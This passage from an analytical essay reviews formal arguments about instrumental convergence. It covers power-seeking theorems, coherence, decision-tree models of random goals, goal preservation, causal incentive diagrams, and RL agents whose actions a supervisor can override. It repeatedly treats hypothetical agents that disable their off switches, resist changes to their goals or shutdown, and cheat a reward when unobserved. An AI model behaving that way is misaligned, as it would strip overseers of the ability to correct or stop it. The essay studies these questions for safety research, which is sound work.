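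This construction needs a small change if someone can switch the agent off. A policy of accepting shutdown after one step earns a total reward of only 1. The agent could earn more by disabling the switch, which forfeits that 1, and then following the policy for many steps. Giving the agent 0 reward forever after its first departure from the policy removes this incentive.

Shah concludes that people might be able to build AI systems that we can model as expected-utility maximisers but that don't pursue goals in the worrying way. The construction shows that coherence excludes no behaviour. Turner's count goes further by showing that coherence over action-observation histories needn't make any first move more common than another.

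Grace (2021) makes two replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. One is that coherence can matter without excluding any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely. That is right, but because of Turner's tie, the argument needs a reason to think some goals over histories are more likely than others.

The other reply gives a possible reason. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. Grace imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Alex's twitching maximises some utility function, but Alex may have conflicting preferences about other things. If Alex can notice and correct the conflict, the twitching will probably stop.

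Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a software assistant that gives away its user's money because it weighs its preferences inconsistently has a reason to change, even though all its purchases are optimal under some utility function.

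In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah largely agreed. The two distinguished weak goals, where an agent is sometimes drawn towards some outcome, from strong goals, where its decisions maximise expected utility. Coherence may push an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Shah objected to the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all, which no coherence theorem establishes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

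It is unclear how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and only guesses that becoming more coherent tends to make an agent more goal-directed. In the same comments, Richard Ngo raised the more basic problem that nobody has satisfactorily defined an agent's internal preferences without relying on its behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with real health, but trying to maximise them would be little help to a doctor designing an artificial liver.

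Ngo's objection weakens Grace's argument as a general claim about advanced AI, but the example of the parked cars shows that the objection is incomplete. Two systems can behave identically today and differently tomorrow because they differ internally. To predict how a particular system will change, we would have to know what its preferences are about, which we can't infer from coherence alone.

### Replacing the off switch with Dreamland

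Dividing the states differently can also change the count, even when all goals are about states. Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

The machine can either switch off, or go to a hub and then make violins or paintings for ever. Suppose its off state is replaced with *m* Dreamland states, and it can stay in any of them indefinitely. A patient enough machine ends up in whichever of the *m* + 2 states has the highest reward. If all the rewards differ, that state is in Dreamland in *m*/(*m* + 2) of the permutations of the rewards. With one Dreamland state, this is the original problem, and the machine switches off in a third of the permutations. With two, it ends up in Dreamland in half of them, and with eight, in 80 per cent.

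Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the power-seeking theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case engineers could remove the danger by giving their agents a Dreamland to enter. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much alike and would value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but it means that the number of states an agent can reach is no longer much of a guide to what it will do, and the original argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number.

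The first option is less reassuring for engineers than it sounds. A machine in Dreamland is still running, so if it values counting sheep, it has a reason to stop anyone from cutting its power. This reason doesn't arise in the model because nothing outside Dreamland can affect a machine inside it there.

The second option shows what the count depends on. Suppose we permute rewards only between groups of states that the machine values alike:

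| States that the goal can tell apart | Permutations that favour being off or in Dreamland |
|---|---|
| Off, violins, paintings | 1/3 |
| Off, any kind of work | 1/2 |
| Eight kinds of sheep-counting, violins, paintings | 4/5 |
| Any kind of sheep-counting, violins, paintings | 1/3 |

The world outside the machine does not differ between the first two rows or between the last two. Without an independent reason to divide the states in one particular way, the majority for work in the first row and the majority for Dreamland in the third are both artefacts of how the states are divided.

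### Who chooses the states?

Turner once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but he rejects this view in *MDPs are not subjective*. When developers train an agent, they decide how to encode what it sees and what it can do. In Pac-Man, the states might be the possible game screens and the actions might be the signals sent to the game. If what the agent sees next depends only on the current screen and its latest action, these encodings and the game together determine the MDP.

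According to Turner, the claim that being caught by the red ghost is really five googolplex different states is a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. If it were true, developers could write reward functions that distinguished all those states, and most of those functions would favour dying at once.

The forum user ofer had raised a subtler case, in which a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the blog is part of the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the possibilities form a regular tree like the one for action-observation histories. If rewards are independent and random, every state has equal POWER. But the blog affects nothing else, and ofer thought it absurd that adding it could remove the incentive to survive.

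Turner agreed that the bias disappears for most goals over the enlarged set of states, but said that the original goals don't depend on the blog and still favour survival. Turner also noted that the log has to keep recording an agent's choices after its death. An ordinary security camera wouldn't do this, since a dead agent can't affect what the camera films. In reply, ofer suggested an agent shut in a box, where it can still act but can't influence anything outside. In a deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present, a complete description of the present would usually record such actions without an added log.

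Turner's defence works against made-up states, because once developers have built a system, they can't change its MDP by describing it differently. But two teams could train the same robot for the same job, one with a log of its actions in the input and one without. If neither team's reward function uses the log, the same behaviour is optimal for both robots, but the counts over all possible reward functions still differ because they include goals that neither team would use.

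The defence doesn't help with Dreamland either. Engineers could build a Dreamland that encodes each kind of sheep-counting separately. The new states would be real by Turner's standard, and the 80 per cent would be a correct count, but it would predict behaviour only if the machine's goals depended on the differences between those states.

### Simple goals and learned goals

Nobody expects AI systems to have goals drawn evenly from all possible utility functions, so the obvious remedy is to weight goals by how likely they are. One common proposal favours simple goals by halving a goal's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Most utility functions over long histories have no short description, so they would get very little weight.

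We can describe a swapped goal by describing the original goal and adding the swap, but this isn't enough for the original result to carry over, because the description also has to specify which swap. With 64 possible swaps this takes six bits, so each swapped goal has a sixty-fourth of the original's weight, and all 64 together only match it. As ofer pointed out, the description must also include enough about the environment to find the swaps, which could easily take more than 100 bits. That would reduce their guaranteed combined weight to a negligible fraction of the original's.

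This doesn't prove that simple goals are neutral about survival, because the swapped goals might have shorter descriptions, so we have to look at the simple goals themselves. "Make as many violins as possible" is simple and favours staying on. "Be off" is even simpler. "Always choose the first option on the list" is also simple, and it gives an agent no reason to protect itself if it only requires the agent to choose correctly whenever it faces a choice. But if the goal is to choose the first option as many times as possible, the agent has a reason to stay on. A preference for simplicity therefore rules out most of the random-twitching goals, but whether the remaining goals favour survival depends on what they are about and on the language we use to measure simplicity.

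Training may give a better reason to expect goals about outcomes. Yudkowsky has argued that if developers grade a system on later results, training will remove a preference for going in circles, even though some utility function over histories would justify it. This answers part of Shah's challenge, since it explains without appealing to the axioms why a system might come to care about results.

The answer also depends on how developers grade the machine's work. A developer who scores only whether the violin is finished favours policies that finish violins, and a machine that learned that goal would usually have a reason to stay on. A developer who also scores each step might teach the machine to care about how it does the work, including whether it stops when asked.

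## Random goals in decision trees

In a Markov decision process, an agent collects rewards at every step and usually discounts later ones. Two philosophers, Gallow and Tarsney, have tested instrumental convergence without either feature. Both study expected-utility maximisers with random goals in decision trees, which are diagrams of an agent's successive choices and the chance events between them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in it. Their theorems don't contradict each other. Their verdicts differ mainly because they let goals be about different things.

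### Even odds between two acts

In Gallow's model, a goal gives a number to each of finitely many possible worlds. A world is a complete history that includes what the agent did, so two different acts cannot lead to the same world. A machine may therefore care about the act of disabling its switch as well as about the violins it makes afterwards. Gallow notes that many formal treatments, including Turner and colleagues', instead let different acts lead to the same result.

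Gallow represents our ignorance of the goal by drawing the numbers at random under three conditions. Every world's number has the same expected value. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. Each world's number is independent of the others.

Suppose a machine with such a goal makes a single choice between leaving its switch alone and disabling it. Gallow proves that the machine is equally likely to prefer either option, whatever the chance of shutdown. This is because we can turn any goal upside down, so that a world three points above average becomes one three points below. The upside-down goal is just as likely as the original, and it reverses the machine's preference. The power-seeking theorems used a different operation, which moved rewards from one state to another.

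With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and each of two others is a fair coin toss between two worlds. If the values follow a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. A coin toss averages two independent values, so its expected utility is less often extreme. For the same reason, the certain act is also worst about 37 per cent of the time. In general, Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to, adding them up and taking the square root. The higher this number, the more likely the act is to be best.

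The first of Gallow's three biases, toward choices that leave less to chance, has no clear connection to Bostrom's list of convergent means. A machine that improves its own mind might leave more to chance, since it can't easily foresee what it would do with a better one. Keeping a new and disruptive machine running might also make history less predictable than switching it off.

### Keeping later choices open

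The second bias appears when an agent makes several choices. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered one prize a day, here for five days. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one, but it must take the last if it has refused the others. The first day's prize is the best of the five in only a fifth of cases, so the agent waits on that day 80 per cent of the time. Yet it is as likely to prefer that prize to any particular later one as the other way round. A first step can be very likely because many plans start with it, even if each of those plans is unlikely.

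An agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, up to a fixed number of rounds. With only one round, it is equally likely to choose either option. With two rounds and normally distributed values, it plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, because playing can lead to a further choice. The model assigns a random value to each possible world, so nothing makes an early death worse than a long life.

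Gallow agrees with Bostrom about the third bias, which is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between violins and paintings, or adopt new desires that will make it choose violins. It can reach two worlds by keeping its desires but only one by changing them. If all the values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Such an agent might resist people who wanted to switch it off to change its desires.

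The bias doesn't hold in every decision. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one again. So the agent best satisfies its original desire by pressing the left button, even though this changes what it wants.

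### Committing to a plan or deciding again

As with money pumps, the result can depend on whether an agent is resolute or sophisticated. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, while a sophisticated agent reasons backwards from what it will want to do at each later step. An agent that can bind its future self behaves like a resolute one.

One of Gallow's cases shows how much the results can differ between sophisticated and resolute machines. A predictor that is never wrong has given a machine 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the machine would later hand one back. Before choosing whether to do so, the machine learns the prediction unless it pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. Suppose it always picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had picked. A sophisticated machine expects that it would keep the paperclip once it knew the prediction, and so would have received nothing.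 It therefore pays 90 to stay ignorant, hands back one more and ends up with 9. A resolute machine doesn't pay to stay ignorant, hands back one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99.

Resolute and sophisticated agents both show the bias towards later choices. Gallow explains a resolute agent's bias by the number of plans that begin with waiting, and a sophisticated agent's by comparing today's prize with the best of the rest. He expects the sizes to differ, and writes that a sophisticated agent is more likely to take the safe option in Russian roulette. But this comparison assumes that a resolute agent is equally likely to pick any plan, which would give the safe option one chance in three when there are two rounds. The plans leave different amounts to chance, so they aren't equally likely to be best. With normally distributed values, both kinds of agent take the safe option about 36 per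 cent of the time. If its desires don't change and nobody is predicting its choices, an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to depart from the best plan later, so deciding again makes no difference.

Resoluteness does affect the bias towards keeping desires. A resolute agent can plan to change its desires and make paintings anyway. If it would carry out that plan, both products are available whether or not it changes its desires, and the odds return to even. The bias therefore depends on the agent expecting its new desires to control what it does.

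### Do better tools help with most goals?

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, more resources or a more capable mind. In the comments on the draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader expected most agents with random goals to acquire technology and resources early, because these would give them more control over the world later. Gallow replied that, given any two complete plans, a resolute agent is equally likely to prefer either one. More plans might begin with the agent seeking power, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

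The reader answered that we can't infer how agents will begin from even odds between complete plans. An agent might make a million small edits to the world, or first improve its technology and then make larger ones. Any two such plans could have even odds, even though almost all the best plans start with the technology. The reader added that we could remove both of Gallow's biases, by making the world deterministic and keeping the number of available actions the same, and still expect most agents to improve their technology. Whether that is right depends on Gallow's third condition, that the values of different worlds are unrelated. Suppose a machine can push a violin one metre north or south, or use a free tool to push it ten metres in either direction. If the four results have independent values from the same distribution, the best one requires the tool half the time. But if the machine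 wants the violin as far north as possible, or as far south as possible, it always takes the tool.

Other readers objected that similar worlds should have similar values. I think they are right about most goals people would give a machine. Someone who wants a violin moved nine metres north will usually be nearly as happy with ten. But similarity doesn't always favour the tool, since a machine whose goal is to keep the violin close to where it started has no use for the tool. To predict how often machines' goals would favour better tools, we need to know how the values of similar results relate, which independent random values leave out.

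### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney attaches utilities only to the final outcomes of a tree, of which there are at least three. What matters about a position in the tree is the set of lotteries that the agent can bring about from there. His random utility functions satisfy three conditions:

- Symmetric: swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
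- Regular: every range of possible utilities has some probability, however small.
- Non-uniform: with probability 1, the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally.

These conditions are weaker than Gallow's in some respects. The utilities needn't be independent, and high ones can be much more common than low ones.

Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. The claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. He applies these tests to four ways of saying that position X gives more power than position Y:

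| Kind of power | X gives more power than Y if | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | all of Y's lotteries lie inside X's set, away from its boundary | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers more than a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | such a copy lies inside X's set, away from its boundary | Strict |

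The proof for inclusion starts from a lottery that X offers and Y doesn't. Each set of lotteries is convex because an agent can randomise between strategies, so some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in Y. Small changes to that function don't alter the ranking, so by regularity the agent has a positive chance of strictly preferring X. It never strictly prefers Y, because X offers everything Y does, and it tosses a coin if they tie. It is therefore more likely to choose X.

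For interiority, take the agent's favourite lottery in Y. X contains every lottery close to it. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, which has probability zero, one of these lotteries is strictly better because it moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Relabelling weakens the result because the extra lotteries may be useful only to agents that would have chosen X anyway. Suppose Y gives violins with probability 1/2, paintings with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise. X offers a choice of two lotteries. One swaps Y's probabilities for violins and paintings, and the other gives paintings with probability 2/3, violins with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. X has more power in the third sense, but an agent that prefers violins chooses Y and one that prefers paintings chooses X, so the odds are even. The power-seeking theorems use a similar idea of a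 copy and also show only that the larger set of options does at least as well.

Gallow warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is worth having in the same way as free birthday candles. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary but thinks they have consequences. An agent that can gain power in the second sense will accept some sacrifice or risk to get it, though the theorem does not quantify how much. The results also cover information, because an agent that learns something without sacrificing anything can still do whatever it would have done without it.

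Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely apply exactly. Tarsney compares them to theorems about infinitely repeated games, which can be informative about games that end.

### Two agents that no ranking can predict

A measure of power that ranked every pair of positions would be more useful, but Tarsney proves that no such ranking can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent has two branches to choose from. On the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

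An easily pleased agent gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, while a hard-to-please agent gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from its one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of its one good outcome. A random agent will almost certainly take the first branch if nearly all the probability is on agents of the first kind, and the second branch if nearly all of it is on agents of the second kind. Both distributions can treat the four outcomes symmetrically, and giving every other utility function a small chance makes them regular. So whichever branch a ranking puts higher, one of these distributions makes the agent more likely to choose the other branch.

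Counting permutations doesn't favor either branch overall. All four versions of the easily pleased agent prefer the first branch, and all four versions of the hard-to-please agent prefer the second, so neither branch has a majority in every orbit. For any four utilities, the first branch is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest combined. Negating the utilities reverses this comparison, so under Gallow's conditions the odds are exactly even. That tie comes from assuming that goals are no more likely to be easy to satisfy than hard.

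### When the prize is absolute power

Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, whatever its goal. Small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as good. If an AI system has a realistic chance of such power, the gaps in the ranking matter much less. They matter more in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

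Even then, how much an agent will risk depends on what it can already get. Suppose the two agents in the table can either take the second branch or attempt to gain absolute power, and failure gives them an outcome they value at 0. The hard-to-please agent makes the attempt if the chance of failure is below 1/2, and the easily pleased agent only if it is below 1/6. If the first branch replaces the second as the alternative, the limit rises to 2/3 for the hard-to-please agent and falls to zero for the easily pleased one, which has nothing left to gain. Tarsney therefore thinks the most useful next step would be to calculate how often agents would seek power when failure is likely and would leave them worse off.

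An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, but he leaves open when seeking power for oneself means disempowering others. Until that is answered, his theorems support a claim about what agents want for themselves, but not about what happens to people.

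### Where the three models part ways

The assumptions of the three models differ as follows:

| | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a goal gives value to | Each state, every time the agent visits it | Complete histories, including the agent's acts | Final outcomes |
| Time | An endless path through finitely many states, usually with discounting | A series of choices, with no discounting | A finite tree, with no discounting |
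| How the goals are weighted | Equally within each orbit | Independent values, equally likely to be high or low | Any symmetric, regular and non-uniform distribution |
| Same result by different routes | Same value, unless the state records the route | Possibly different values | Same value |
| What favours an option | A copy of the other option's possibilities | More later choices and less left to chance | A larger set of lotteries |

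The last three rows explain most of the disagreement. Suppose a machine can make violins now, or go to a workshop where it can make either violins or paintings. Tarsney counts two relevant outcomes, violins and paintings. The machine goes to the workshop if it prefers paintings and tosses a coin if it prefers violins, so it goes three times in four, provided the two never tie. Gallow treats violins made now and violins made in the workshop as different worlds, which makes three worlds in total. If their values come from the same distribution, the workshop leads to the best world two times in three. Both models therefore favor the workshop, but Tarsney's favors it more strongly.

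In other cases their results also differ in direction. If the player of Russian roulette cares only about whether it ends up alive, half of Tarsney's random agents take the safe option, but Gallow's agents mostly play, because Gallow's model treats surviving one round and surviving two as different worlds with unrelated values.

The case that matters most for shutdown is survival. Tarsney argues that a dead agent has only one lottery available, and that a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as death. This argument fails in Gallow's model because being dead and being alive but idle are different worlds, and an agent may prefer being dead. The argument works for a machine that cares only about how many violins exist, but not for one that also cares about its own conduct.

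Tarsney briefly considers such preferences. A strong enough aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so he suggests that weaker forms of convergence might survive. This seems right if attitudes to acts are small compared with the differences between outcomes. As these attitudes get larger, the odds move towards even, which is Gallow's result for a single choice. Neither model shows how large these attitudes are in a trained machine, or whether training makes aversion more common than attraction. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

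### What promoting a goal means

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges an earlier step. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal, and the paper asks what "promotes" means. The natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it raises the goal's probability, but this definition needs a baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for someone who will get a job only by doing nothing.

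On Sharadin's preferred version of this account, doing one act rather than another promotes a goal if the goal is more probable given the first act than given the second. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but it doesn't promote every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

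Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. Acquiring money doesn't make the world more like one where a person has gum, so this view supports the argument even less.

Decision trees already include the comparison, because an agent always chooses between particular branches, but Sharadin shows how much depends on which alternatives are available. The gum example is less decisive against a strict maximiser, which, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, would take free money for even a tiny gain in certainty. Delay or risk could easily outweigh such a small gain.

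For open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, extra resources remain useful. Sharadin replies that having a fortune is different from pursuing one, which is harder and can fail in worse ways. He also sees no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended. Both are fair objections to an argument about almost all goals, but they are less reassuring if developers deliberately build machines with open-ended goals and acquiring resources becomes easy.

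### Does an agent have to keep its goal?

Gallow's agents tend to keep their desires because they judge the future by what they want now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

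A forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and stops on the second. She was working towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so on this view she was never instrumentally irrational.

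The critic who presented the example replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one unless she kept the goal. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that the goal goes unmet only after Marian has given it up.

The critic is right in a decision tree. If a blue wall has a utility of 1 and an unfinished one 0, pressing the button leads to 1 and not pressing it leads to 0. An agent that maximises its present expected utility presses the button, because its utility function covers outcomes after the goal is gone. But this follows from how the model defines a goal. Another commenter contrasted an agent that values all future states by its present standards with one that values each state by the standards it will have at the time. The second agent might change its goal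 to something very easy if it could. In the same discussion, Southan denied that the argument assumes either kind of agent, and defined a goal more loosely as an end that an agent intends to bring about.

Tarsney's model can't settle the dispute because he assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change. Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI system might well protect its goals if people built it to judge the future by its present values. Whether a machine resists a change to its goal then depends on how it evaluates a future in which it wants something else, which designers might be able to influence.

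## Incentives read off causal diagrams

Engineers often know how a machine connects to its surroundings before they know exactly what it will value. A causal influence diagram records those connections. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram's arrows alone, without probabilities or utilities, determine which incentives can arise.

The diagram has separate nodes for decisions, for utilities and for everything else that matters, and its causal arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision shows something the agent knows when it decides. For the machine with a switch, the main path is

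decision → switch → continued operation → utility.

Another arrow runs from the person's choice to continued operation, because the machine stops only if the person uses a working switch. A further arrow runs directly from the decision to utility, because disabling the switch directly reduces utility. We turn the diagram into a model by adding a formula for every node except the decision and probabilities for anything left to chance, so many models can fit the same diagram.

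### Control that is useful and control that is possible

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting X as well as making its own decision:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and *g* of E[U_*g*].

Here π is the agent's policy, U is its utility, and *g* is a new rule for X that uses only X's existing causes. With the original numbers (a 0.2 chance that the person uses the switch and a penalty of 0.05 for disabling it), the machine does best by disabling the switch, which gives it an expected utility of 0.95. If it could also choose what the person does, it would leave the switch alone and get 1, so the person's choice has positive value of control.

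But the machine cannot affect that choice in this diagram. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same objection in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, using chess as an example. By this measure, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it cannot cause this.

An instrumental control incentive requires the ability as well. Let X_*d* be the value X would have had if the agent had made decision *d*. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some *d* for which

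E[U with X set to X_*d*] ≠ E[U],

where both sides take into account what the agent observes. On the left, X behaves as if the agent had decided *d*, while the actual decision has its usual effects by every other route. In the example, the machine disables the switch and expects 0.95. If it had paid the cost but the switch still worked, it would expect 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The switch's state makes a difference, so the machine has an instrumental control incentive on the switch.

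Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without a path from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't affect X, and without a path from X to utility, changing X doesn't affect utility. Either way, the decision can't affect utility through X, so there is no incentive. To prove the converse, they take any diagram with such a path and build a model in which the incentive exists. Every variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The agent's best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but if X took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would be 0.

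An analysis restricted to one decision can still cover a system that makes a single prediction, or the choice of a whole policy in an MDP. To analyse an agent that decides repeatedly, researchers can fix its later behaviour and leave only the present decision open, but the result then depends on the behaviour they fix. Suppose the switch only sends a signal, and the machine decides afterwards whether to stop. If we assume that it will obey, it has an incentive to control the switch now. The incentive disappears if we assume that it will ignore the signal, because the switch then affects nothing it values, yet this machine is no safer than the obedient one. Everitt and colleagues credit Lee and Bareinboim (2020) with a criterion that covers several decisions, but it identifies the observations an agent can use, not the variables it would control.

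### What a path proves

Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of goals, and the power-seeking theorems concern most of them. A path in a diagram establishes only that at least one model has the incentive. These four all fit the diagram of the switch:

| Utility of being off | Cost of disabling the switch | Best decision | Instrumental control incentive on the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Disable it | Yes |
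| 0 | 0.3 | Leave it alone | Yes |
| 1 | 0.05 | Leave it alone | No |
| 2 | 0.05 | Leave it alone | Yes |

A machine can therefore have the incentive and still do nothing to the switch. If disabling the switch lowers the machine's utility by 0.3, the machine would gain from a broken switch, but not enough to make breaking it worthwhile. If being off is worth 2, the machine does better if the switch works. The definition covers both cases because it requires only that expected utility would differ, in either direction and by any amount. Everitt and colleagues accept that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives.

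In this example, as long as the person sometimes uses the switch, the incentive vanishes only if being off is worth exactly 1. A value drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never equal 1, so nearly every goal would produce the incentive. This result is less informative than the claim that most goals favour staying on, because it also counts the goals that favour being off.

The absence of a path is more informative because it shows that no model fitting the diagram has the incentive, so there is no need to count or weigh goals. But drawing the arrows requires an assumption about goals. If a machine might care about its switch for its own sake, as Gallow's agents might, the diagram needs an arrow from the switch directly to utility, and omitting that arrow rules out all such goals by assumption.

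### Two diagrams that fit the same data

Suppose the machine's decision completely determines whether the switch works, and machines that disable it always get more utility. In one possible causal diagram, the decision affects the switch and the switch affects utility. In another, the decision affects both directly, and the state of the switch has no effect on utility. The two diagrams can give the same probability for every combination of events, whatever policy the machine follows. Everitt and colleagues give a pair of diagrams that differ in this way. The variable has value of control and an instrumental control incentive only in the diagram with an arrow from it to utility. Either diagram is valid under some older definitions of a causal influence diagram.

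An experiment can decide between them. If someone reconnects the switch after the machine has disabled it and the machine's earnings fall, the switch was affecting utility. The arrows can therefore be justified independently, and an incentive that depends on them need not be an artefact. But data about what agents do and earn may not be enough, because some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. Many of the arrows for an existing system follow from how its designers built it, but the arrows for a future system that might find its own ways to influence people are largely guesses.

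### The diagram that training optimises

A correct diagram of the world can also be the wrong one for predicting a trained agent. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study MDPs in which the action that takes place may differ from the one the agent chose, for instance because a supervisor overrides it. They compare four ways of training an agent by reward:

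- Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action on the assumption that the agent will take the best-looking action at every later step.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent's own policy will choose the later actions.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the later actions that really occur, including overrides.
- Evolution strategies try out variations on a policy and favour those that earn more reward.

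In an ordinary MDP, the objectives behind all four algorithms lead to an optimal policy. When someone can override the agent's actions, the objectives can lead to different policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the values that would be correct if nobody ever intervened, which generalises an earlier result about safely interruptible agents. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for future overrides but not for a possible override of the present action. A policy that maximises reward accounts for both. The convergence proofs assume that the algorithm stores a separate value for each action in each state and keeps trying them all, so they don't cover large neural networks.

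In one test, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulated task, it earns 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks how its policy behaves in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. Two further tests use small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch before a supervisor can use it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

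| Training method | Oversight test | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Chooses the real task, tries to cheat and gets caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in the simulation and cheats on the real task | Yes | No |

Every method in a column faces the same world, so a diagram of that world can't explain why the methods behave differently. The relevant diagram is the one whose utility the algorithm maximises, and for Q-learning that diagram describes a world without overrides. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable in the oversight test, even though they earn the least reward, because they reveal the flaw in the reward function.

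An agent that ignores interference from a supervisor also ignores damage to itself, such as drunkenness in the whisky world. Designers can avoid this by recording the agent's intended action in the whisky world, so that drunkenness counts as part of how the world works, and recording the executed action when a supervisor steps in. This choice of description changes what the agent learns. Published diagrams of the situation also differ. Langlois and Everitt's diagram has an arrow from the override rule to the policy, but *Discovering Agents* (2022) leaves it out because it might suggest that the agent can observe the override before acting.

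### Removing a path on purpose

Q-learning ignores overrides because of how it calculates values. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose deliberately training agents to ignore a chosen causal path. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. People's political beliefs might be an example.

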